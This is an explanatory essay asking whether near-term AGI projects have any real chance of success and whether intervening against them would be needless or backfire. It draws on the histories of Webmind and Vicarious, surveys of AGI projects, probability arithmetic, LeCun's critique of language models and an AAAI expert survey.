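# Do Near-Term AGI Projects Have Any Real Chance, and Would Intervening Against Them Be Needless or Counterproductive?

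## What is being claimed, and about which projects?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The contrast is with narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess and does nothing else. The term caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed too far in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the years of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

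An AGI project is an organised effort whose declared aim is to build AGI. Around 2008 to 2012, these projects were mostly small start-ups, and outsiders commonly dismissed them. The ones that matter now are far larger. In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay in favour of stopping AGI, Aguirre (2025) names DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies whose founders set out specifically to develop it, and describes Meta and Microsoft as now pursuing much the same goal. Several of these are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that human-level AGI has gone within a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

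People who oppose acting against near-term AGI projects often argue that the projects have almost no chance of succeeding soon, so acting against them is unnecessary or would do harm. These are three separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

### Three claims

The no-chance claim is that a given project has a near-zero chance (below about 1%) of building AGI in the near term. The needlessness claim is that intervention, meaning any step outsiders take to stop, slow or redirect AGI projects, is therefore not worth the trouble. The backfire claim is that intervention would raise the risk its supporters want to lower.

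The backfire claim does not depend on the no-chance claim. Someone who gives OpenAI an even chance of building AGI by 2030 may still oppose a pause because they think a less careful rival would take the lead. Someone else may be sure that every current project will fail and see no harm in a public warning about them. But if no project will ever build AGI, there is no risk for an intervention to raise. A critic who holds both claims therefore has to say whether the intervention would raise the chances of a competitor, a government or some later project. Otherwise the critic must mean harms other than backfire, such as wasted money, lost medical research or the embarrassment of people who warned too early, which are still real.

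The claim that intervention is needless depends partly on the claim that these projects have no chance, but it also needs other premises. People rightly insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, because the premium is small compared with the loss. Similarly, intervening against a project that will almost certainly fail is needless only if the burdens of intervening outweigh the reduction in danger. The claim also assumes that waiting is safe, which requires that clear signs of AGI appear years ahead and that governments can act within those years. If either condition fails, they may act too late. A failed project can also help later ones, because its staff move to other firms, its published methods stay in use, and its investors learn what to fund next. Calling intervention needless because a project will fail therefore assumes either that the project will not make a later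 one much more likely to succeed, or that someone can deal with the later one when it comes.

### What would count as success

By the loosest definition of AGI in use, the claim that near-term projects have no chance is already false. On 6 September 2026, two days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more tentative: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang had made a similar announcement in March, to which Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, responded that no one can agree on what AGI means. In August, between the two announcements, Huang called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares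 AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, whose title suggests a commercial motive.

But some people who don't sell chips agree with Huang, so his motive doesn't settle the question. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four academics there, including a philosopher, a linguist and a computer scientist, argued in an invited comment in *Nature* that AGI is already here.

There is no generally accepted test for AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, a research association, notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compares Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning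 from one step to the next. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's other results were uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. In response to Huang, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

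Genewein and colleagues set a somewhat higher bar, counting a system as AGI if it performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. One of them, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, elsewhere calls a bar of roughly this height "Minimal AGI". The group adds that today's models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. On this definition, the date of AGI depends on how fast the weakest skills improve, so high scores in mathematics do little to bring it closer.

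OpenAI's charter uses a different kind of standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre sets a still higher standard, requiring autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Superintelligence is more demanding than any of these. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, so a project could build AGI without ever getting close to superintelligence.

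The definition at the start of this section, "nearly all the intellectual work people can do", sets a standard between the abilities of the median person and those of Aguirre's top performers. The median person cannot draft a merger agreement or find a fault in a compiler, but some people do this work for a living, so an AGI must do it about as well as a competent practitioner. The definition excludes plumbing and surgery, except for the thinking involved.

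Some researchers object to the word "general" itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, one of them the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argue that people are good at what they evolved to do and cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had replied to an earlier form of this argument by saying that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

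Both sides can be right, since one is talking about brains with unlimited resources and the other about brains as they are. Their dispute matters less to the no-chance claim than its intensity suggests. If AGI means competence at every computable task, no project will ever build it, and the claim is true by definition. But according to the same paper, an AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful". A machine that could do most office jobs and most scientific research would have the same effects on the world whether or not we called it AGI.

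Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they share a meaning of AGI because they all use the term. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, from the variety of tasks a system can do to the variety of data it can take in. Two people can therefore disagree about whether near-term AGI projects have any chance while expecting the same machines. People can also change the definition to suit their position. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, which ties the meaning of the term to whatever the latest product does well. Sceptics, conversely, can be tempted to raise the standard each time a model meets it.

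### How soon, and whose chance

From here on, "near-term" means within ten years of the date of the claim, which covers all of the following forecasts. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Masayoshi Son had earlier said by 2030, and Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within reach in a decade or less. The ten-year period runs to the end of 2036 for a claim made today, and ended in 2020 for a claim made about a start-up in 2010.

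Whether a project's chance of success counts as near-zero depends on the length of the period. If a project has a 0.2% chance of success each year, constant and independent from year to year, its chance in any one year is near-zero. Its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%, which is above the 1% line.

The same arithmetic applies across projects, so a critic who is right that each project is very unlikely to succeed could still badly underestimate the chance that at least one will. Suppose there are 50 AGI projects, each with a 0.2% chance of success over the whole ten years. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.998^50, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%.

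But the projects may not be independent. They may all lack the same idea, and then they will all fail for the same reason. To see how much this matters, let *q* be the chance that the approach they share can work at all within the period, and let *r* be each project's chance of success if it can. One project's overall chance is then *q* × *r*, and the field's is *q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^50), assuming that the projects succeed or fail independently once the approach works. Every row below gives a single project the same 0.2%:

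| Chance that the shared approach can work | One project's chance if it can | One project's overall chance | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but the range is informative. Knowing a single project's odds doesn't tell us which row describes the field. We also need a view about why projects fail. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's view that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to real intelligence. If he is right, developers who rely on language models alone will fail together, and their number matters little. Other projects could still succeed. LeCun's own company, AMI, is building a different kind of system, whose prospects don't depend on language models leading to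 real intelligence.

The choice of row also changes what an intervention can achieve. With 50 independent projects, shutting one down lowers the field's chance of success only from about 9.5% to 9.3%. In the bottom row, shutting one down achieves nothing, because the other 49 will all succeed anyway if the missing idea turns up. The odds in that row also jump for every project at once when somebody finds and publishes the idea, which is a problem for anyone planning to wait for them to rise gradually.

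### Kinds of intervention

"Intervention" covers acts as different as writing an essay and bombing a building. Roughly in order of force:

1. Warning: telling the public, officials or the researchers themselves about a danger.
2. Persuasion: asking a project's leaders, staff or backers to stop or change course.
3. Funding choices: refusing a project money, or paying for other work instead.
4. Voluntary limits: promises by developers not to train or release certain systems.
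5. Regulation: licences, safety requirements, liability for harm, or caps on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.
6. Export controls: bans on selling chips, tools or models to certain foreign buyers.
7. Treaty: limits that several states accept and check on one another.
8. Coercion: seizure, sabotage or military force.

The order is approximate, since a strict licensing law can restrict a developer more than a poorly enforced export ban. A pause, meaning a halt to the training of more capable models for some period, could fall at several points in the order, because developers could agree to one, a parliament could impose one, or states could write one into a treaty. Real proposals usually combine several kinds of intervention. Aguirre, for example, wants governments to track and cap compute, hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems,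 and demand more safety evidence as the risk rises, with international agreements to follow.

An objection to one kind of intervention may not apply to another. The worry that work will move abroad is serious for a national law but much weaker for a treaty that the main rival has signed. Force may drive a project into secrecy, but an investor who quietly declines to fund it gives it no new reason to hide. Milder interventions are not always safer. If talk of AGI attracts new people to the race, a widely publicized warning may do more harm than a little-known rule about reporting compute.

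## How have projects that set out to build AGI fared?

Some of the people most afraid of AGI gave the projects trying to build it almost no chance. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalls meeting a man at an early AGI conference who ran a funded AGI project inside a large corporation. The man had better credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience and plenty of computing power. Over lunch, Yudkowsky learned that the man was a creationist. He concluded that "there was no test you needed to pass" to start an AGI project, and he no longer panicked when another project promised general intelligence within five years.

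Yudkowsky attributed the state of the AGI field to a selection effect. In the early days of AI, very able people such as John McCarthy worked on general intelligence because nobody yet knew how hard it was. By 2008 the most able people did know, and someone like Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, understood what he could and couldn't do and made his career in mainstream AI. That left AGI mostly to people who underestimated the problem. Yudkowsky placed them above the average scientist but below the leading researchers in mainstream AI, with a few exceptions.

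He based this ranking on thin evidence, mainly conversations at conferences and a look at people's websites. But the selection argument doesn't depend on the ranking. If people who understand a problem avoid it because they think it is out of reach, most of those who announce a date for solving it will have misjudged it.

Yudkowsky thought the individual researchers were harmless, but he did not conclude that AGI was far off or that nobody needed to worry. He feared "the mob of them", who could learn from one another's partial successes and "accumulate hacks as a community". Natural selection had produced human intelligence in much the same way, by keeping lucky accidents and building on them, and he thought even an average engineer was a far better designer than natural selection. He also allowed that a breakthrough might bring people of Norvig's ability back into the field. In that case,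 nobody could tell from the current researchers how well their successors would understand safety.

He had said that it was too early to talk about regulation, but journalists were already asking him whether laws were needed to stop people like the corporate researcher. If Yudkowsky was right about where the danger lay, such a law would have missed the danger, because it would have stopped a man who was going to fail anyway while the community went on sharing its results.

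Not everyone who worried about AGI dismissed the start-ups. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited transcript of a phone call, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, says he would look for important advances from neuroscientists, AGI start-ups and, among the big companies, only Google. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and now runs Anthropic, thought that Google or Facebook might change everyone's view of intelligent systems within a few years. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, guessed that the fastest route to AGI would be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is roughly what a community accumulating hacks would build.

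### Vicarious and the imagined wave

In 2012 Vicarious, a Californian start-up that hoped to build AGI, raised $15 million from the venture capital firm Founders Fund and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures. The news alarmed a member of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, this member imagined the deal leading to $450 million in funding over ten years, enough for 30 projects of the same size. If a third of that money went to basic research on AGI, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years at roughly $100,000 each.

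Another member replied that 1,500 person-years was not very much. AI-related fields probably had 10,000 researchers, who produced at least 10,000 person-years of work every year, so over the same ten years the wave would add only about 1.5% to the total. Private projects might be more promising than academic ones, but the member found it implausible that they were a hundred times more promising.

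The comparison works only if ordinary AI research counts as work towards AGI, and people in the thread disagreed about that. One thought that machine learning had little in common with AGI theory. Another answered that machine learning seemed to be uncovering "all kinds of domain-general ways of learning and reasoning". The second view now looks more accurate, since today's leading models came out of machine learning. But it also makes the original reply less comforting, because it means the start-ups' share of the work was small because thousands of other people were working towards AGI without calling it that.

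Both sides counted people but not compute, and they treated the money as if it would be spread evenly. In fact, Vicarious alone later raised $250 million, more than half of the imagined wave of funding, from backers including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. By the time it was sold in 2022, it described itself as a "turnkey robotics solutions integrator". The newsletter Import AI (2022) called it a lab that had spent "the better part of a decade trying to build superintelligence".

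Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious and split it in two. The chief executive, Scott Phoenix, joined Alphabet's industrial robotics business, Intrinsic, with a team of engineers and business staff. The chief technology officer, Dileep George, joined DeepMind with a smaller group.

Someone in the 2012 thread had partly predicted this. They wrote that if AGI was not yet feasible, the money might end up funding something else, as had happened with nanotechnology, where investors and governments meant to fund molecule-sized robots but chemists ended up spending the money. They wondered what AI's equivalent of chemistry would be, and another member suggested "Narrow AI and machine learning?" Vicarious failed as an AGI project, but its researchers kept working on AI, and some took what they had learned to a much stronger laboratory.

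### From Webmind to OpenCog

Ben Goertzel's company Webmind began in 1997 with the aim of creating and selling "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". A week after it closed, Goertzel, a former lecturer in mathematics, computer science and psychology, wrote *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), an unusually candid history of the company and of what it is like to run an AGI project.

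Webmind's design treated a mind as a huge population of small software agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. The team grouped the agents into modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and goals and feelings. In the meantime, the company planned to support itself with simpler products, starting with a program that read the news and predicted financial markets. During the internet boom, investors did not need to understand any of this. One backer pitched the company to others as a "cocktail party investment", which would give them something to talk about even if it turned out to be a swindle.

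The staff grew to 130, 60 of them in Brazil. In 1999, as the modules began to work together, Goertzel thought that real intelligence was very close. Then the code became too complicated, and the team rewrote the core of the system from scratch. As the end of 2000 approached, he again thought they had almost succeeded. Early in 2001 all the modules finally ran together across many machines, but the system proved very hard to tune because hundreds of settings affected one another. It was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously.

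Meanwhile, the market predictor was nearly impossible to sell because clients had met too many frauds and clever people fooling themselves. The money ran out in April 2001, leaving Goertzel with what he called a "wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine". According to a notice from Webmind Inc., the company had expected to complete it in mid-2002.

The collapse of technology shares explains why Webmind closed when it did, but not why its machine could not think. The machine was designed to learn as a child does, and the project never got as far as testing whether it could. Nobody knew how far the program was from intelligence, so "¾ finished" can only have described the plan and the code.

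Goertzel carried on through a new company, Novamente, and then through OpenCog, an open-source framework. Novamente made its money from applied projects. By 2010 he and his colleagues had built perhaps 40% of his latest design, CogPrime, but they had mostly chosen the parts that were useful for Novamente's projects rather than those best for AGI. Goertzel estimated that 33 people and $25 million would probably get him to an AGI "toddler" within five years, and that he could do it for as little as $10 million by hiring more of the team outside the United States. He was sure the design was sound, and said his estimate of what he needed had hardly changed in five years.

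Ten years later there was still no AI with a toddler's abilities. OpenCog was still active, and Goertzel was also leading SingularityNET, an open AI platform that used OpenCog's technology. Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, was running an AGI project called NARS at Temple University, and a researcher who had worked on NARS had started another AGI project. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, had co-founded DeepMind.

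Goertzel's record is a good reason to ignore a founder's own estimate of how close a project is. He was sincere and knew the design better than anyone, but he was repeatedly wrong about the timing. His record is weaker evidence about whether CogPrime could have worked, because nobody ever funded the full team he wanted. When we estimate a project's chance of success, running out of money counts as failure just as a bad idea does, but it is no evidence of how a well-funded project would do.

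### Counting the projects

Vicarious and Webmind are only two cases, and they are well known partly because they attracted a lot of money and attention. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project by searching earlier technical surveys, the field's own journal and conference proceedings, and the web. He found 45, which he called a lower bound because he could count only projects that had published something about themselves.

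Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated Baum's earlier search and added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects and concluded that there had been at least 70 in 2017. Most of the projects Baum had missed were small private companies.

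They counted a project as active if it had published any visible update in the previous three years, even a blog post that showed no progress. They left out groups working on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because there were too many deep learning projects to survey one by one and they would have far outnumbered the rest. They separately listed another 39 projects that advertised work on AGI but showed little sign of doing any.

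Most of the 72 were tiny:

| Approximate full-time staff | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 |

The size bands are rough because Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered funding, publications and other signs of size. Projects ranged from what appeared to be one person's hobby to efforts with more than 100 full-time staff. Vicarious was one of two projects in the 30-to-50 band. The four in the top band were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

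Eighteen of the projects had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no position on safety for the other 38, more than half of the total. Some of these may have been working on safety privately, and many were so small that their neglect probably endangered nobody, though a few were large and well funded. In the earlier survey, Baum had found corporate projects more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. DeepMind and OpenAI were collaborating on safety research.

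AGI projects rarely end with a public admission of failure. Of the 70 active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020 by a generous definition. Several of the others had stopped because an academic leader retired or moved on, and Microsoft had bought and dissolved one, the Canadian company Maluuba. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat founded in 1984, was still counted as active in 2020.

### What the failures show

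No project had built AGI by the end of 2020, so anyone who predicted in 2010 that none of the start-ups of the day would do it within ten years was right. Bigger efforts, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s, had also disappointed. This record gives a base rate (the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way), which is a good guide to the prospects of a new start-up with a website, five employees and a five-year plan. Such a project will almost certainly run out of money, turn into something else or fade away.

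But the record is too short to show that each project's chance of success was below 1%. If 70 projects each had a 1% chance, independent of the others, the probability that all of them would fail would be about one half (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). We could reject a 1% chance only after about 300 failures in a row, when the probability of such a run would fall below 5%, the usual statistical threshold. We would need even more failures if projects tend to fail for the same reasons, as they might (see the first section).

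The count also isn't final, because a ten-year forecast about the projects of 2017 runs to the end of 2027. By the loosest definition of AGI, OpenAI has already built it, so at least one of those 70 projects has succeeded. That is a rate of at least 1.4%, which is above the 1% threshold.

A bigger problem is that the projects were so unequal that a very low base rate could be compatible with a serious chance of AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four largest projects in 2020 had a 10% chance of building AGI, and each of the other 68 had a 0.1% chance. A project picked at random would have about a 0.65% chance. If the projects were independent, all 72 would fail about 61% of the time, even though there was a 34% chance that at least one of the four largest would succeed.

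A commenter in the 2012 thread on *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* thought a project likely to work would be hard to tell in advance from the "thousands of ambitious AGI projects that simply fail". At first this was probably true. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Demis Hassabis walking nervously on stage at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010 to talk about ways of building AGI, and stalling before he could say the word. Nothing in that scene would have distinguished DeepMind from the projects that Yudkowsky had learned to ignore.

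By 2017, DeepMind belonged to Google, and Baum named it as one of the three largest AGI projects, alongside OpenAI and the Human Brain Project. DeepMind and OpenAI both began with the declared aim of building AGI, and both had some help from people who feared it. Both are now frontier developers. Even if neither ever builds AGI, they have achieved far more than the record of a typical AGI project would have led people to expect.

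Large projects have also not led to AGI, including Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The latter worked across 19 countries with large-scale support from the European Commission, which hoped that simulating a brain might help to revive Europe's economy. A sceptic can fairly say that money and staff do not rescue a bad approach. But the common causes of failure among small projects, such as a missed payroll, a retiring professor or a machine too slow to experiment on, hardly apply to a company with billions of dollars. Such a company could still fail if its method cannot reach AGI at any budget, and we can't learn whether that is the case by counting failed start-ups.

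The people working on AGI projects have also changed. Yudkowsky's selection effect depended on the ablest researchers staying away because they thought AGI was out of reach. After deep learning began to produce striking results in the early 2010s, many of them joined companies that openly said they were building AGI. In 2008, Yudkowsky had allowed for a breakthrough much like this one. The failure rate of earlier projects is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of later ones.

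His fear of the community has proved better founded than his contempt for its members. Fitzgerald and colleagues left Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, off their list of AGI projects because it focused on narrow AI. But in 2017 its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They published it, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Someone who watched only the declared AGI projects would have missed one of the most important steps towards AGI, even after correctly judging nearly all of those projects hopeless.

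## Why do some researchers think today's methods cannot reach AGI soon?

A frontier developer has the money and staff that most AGI start-ups lacked, but it will still fail if its method cannot produce AGI. The leading developers rely mainly on large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Some researchers think such systems lack abilities AGI needs. Others doubt that these systems will lead to AGI soon, citing surveys of experts, the number of things that would have to go right together, or a mathematical proof.

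### Text and the physical world

The best-known critic of language models is Yann LeCun, who raised a reported $1 billion for his company AMI, according to Dina. In September 2026 he told ECCV, a computer vision conference, that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, however well a model scores in mathematics and programming. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 published a translation of the speech, titled *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

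A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can give every possible next token a probability. Video has no such list, because the next frame could differ from the current one in countless ways. Much of it is also impossible to predict. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody is about to walk in, which the current frame doesn't show. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul a month later that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

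At ECCV, LeCun drew some of his evidence from everyday life. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Engineers have billions of hours of recordings of what human drivers saw and did, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher with almost no instruction, but no robot can.

He also compared how much data language models and children take in. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. The translation gives a four-year-old 60,000 waking hours, which must be a mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. With a realistic 16,000 waking hours, or eleven a day, the total is 2,000,000 × 16,000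 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. By this measure, a four-year-old has seen about as much data as a language model has read.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts the future as a compact description instead of an image, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a small version that learns from recordings of a simulated robot's camera images and actions:

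1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current image into a short list of numbers, *z*, called an embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes *z* and the robot's next action and guesses the embedding of the next image.
3. The encoder processes the real next image. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared distance between the guess and the real embedding.
4. On its own, this rule has a useless solution, known as collapse: the encoder can give every image the same embedding, which makes prediction perfect. A second rule therefore penalises embeddings that do not spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. It checks the cloud's shape along 1,024 random directions. The quantity that training minimises is the prediction error plus 0.1 times this penalty.
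5. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It tries out random sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps those that end nearest the goal's embedding, and generates new sequences like them until it has a good plan.
6. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the system then looks again and makes a new plan, because errors build up the further ahead it predicts.

Training does little to make the encoder keep the flicker of a lamp or the movement of individual leaves, since trying to predict them would only raise the error. But a predictor that gives only one answer cannot represent both possibilities when a car might turn left or right. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to add a variable whose values represent different possible futures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have studied one probabilistic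 form of JEPA only in theory and in toy experiments.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of what a frontier language model has, and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm and finding a way between two rooms. It planned up to 48 times faster than systems built on a large, ready-made vision model, with competitive results. Its prediction error also rose reliably when it was shown physically implausible events. This is good evidence that JEPA can learn some simple physics with little computing power. It is not evidence that language models will fail, because they could still work well for tasks such as drafting contracts even if JEPA is better at tasks such as pushing blocks.

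The strength of LeCun's case depends on what AGI has to do. Loading a dishwasher is not intellectual work, and LeCun grants that AI can write code, pass law exams and win mathematical olympiads. A system could therefore do nearly all the intellectual work people do and still be unable to load a dishwasher. His objection is stronger for work such as engineering or experimental science, which requires judging how objects will behave. But frontier models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and several developers are working on world models, which predict what will happen in an environment. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, generates interactive worlds.

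The comparison with a child's eyesight is also weaker than it looks. An hour of staring at a wall produces a great many bytes but very little information, whereas text condenses what millions of people have worked out. People born blind receive almost none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet they become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. Their example shows that a person can reach human-level intelligence without anything like 10^14 bytes of video. It doesn't show that text is enough, because blind people also learn about the physical world through touch, movement and hearing.

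Even if LeCun is right about language models, frontier developers could switch to another method. The encoder and predictor in LeWorldModel are both transformers, like language models. A developer that agreed with him could train a very large JEPA on the chips it already owns. His argument is therefore much stronger evidence that one method will fail than that the companies using it will fail.

### Learning quickly and on the job

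LeCun's driving example is about data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has long argued that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills rather than skill itself, because training on enough data can produce skill at almost any one task. In his keynote, LeCun proposed a similar measure based on how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. If today's systems do badly on this measure, they may fail at the parts of intellectual work that have few precedents, such as when a scientist has to understand an idea a colleague had last week or a manager has to settle a new kind of quarrel.

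Children are not obviously more efficient learners overall if LeCun's own figures are right and a four-year-old has taken in as many bytes as a language model. Their advantage shows when they meet a new task, because they can build on what they already know. The 17-year-old brings 17 years of seeing and moving to the first driving lesson. Language models do something similar when they learn a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions, so the disagreement is about how far this ability extends.

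Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples and badly to cases outside that range. If so, high scores on a benchmark may show only that the training data covered the benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a similar complaint, citing evidence that test material has leaked into training data, that some prominent tests are badly constructed, and that developers optimise for the scores.

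This complaint applies less to ARC-AGI-3 than to most tests, because its environments are unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is hard to explain if language models can only recombine what they have seen. The result doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person, and an unfamiliar game is much simpler than an unfamiliar job. But the gap that Marcus and Chollet describe now looks like a matter of degree.

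A related objection concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning while working. A new employee improves over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses a lesson when the record of that lesson drops out of the text it is working with. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving Astra's earlier reasoning eliminated nearly all of the shortfall in its score. Developers can also let a model keep notes, search its earlier work or train again on what it has done. But remembering a career's worth of lessons is much harder than remembering one game, and notes may not be enough.

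AI may also not need to learn as efficiently as people do, because it can read far more than any person, run many copies of itself at once, and try thousands of approaches that no employee would have time for. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results quickly, and worst where each attempt takes months or people disagree about what counts as success, as they often do in management and politics. A sceptic trying to show that current methods cannot reach AGI should probably focus on work where results are slow or disputed.

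Some sceptics accept that a better method will come but think it would take more than a decade to go from the first papers to AGI. The history of language models doesn't settle this. OpenAI went from its first GPT model in 2018 to GPT-6 Astra in eight years, and a new method would start with far more compute, better software and many more researchers. Sceptics can reply that, if language models are a dead end, those eight years still did not produce AGI. That is a good reason not to expect AGI within ten years of the first papers, but it doesn't justify putting the chance below 1%.

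### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Press accounts changed the wording. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, replaced "current AI approaches" with language models, while TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described the question as being about more computing power and data.

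Such a large majority deserves attention because many of these people have spent their careers learning which problems in AI are harder than they look. They were also more independent of the frontier developers than most people who predict AGI soon. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. Because of this independence, however, few of them can have seen the developers' unreleased work.

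The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), while slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the AGI questions attracted similar shares, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to answer.

A bigger problem for the no-chance claim is that the question was about scaling alone. AGI projects also change how a system learns, how long it works on a problem and what tools it can use. For example, AAAI's own chapter on reasoning discusses making language models more reliable with "large reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In the survey, 61.8% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic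 AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. A developer can try to meet that need by connecting a language model to a proof checker or a planning program. Somebody could therefore answer "very unlikely" to the question about scaling and still expect one of today's developers to succeed.

"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could choose it, and someone who chooses "very unlikely" may mean 5%. Neither answer implies a chance below 1%, so the survey would not support the claim that these projects have no chance, even if all of them relied only on scaling.

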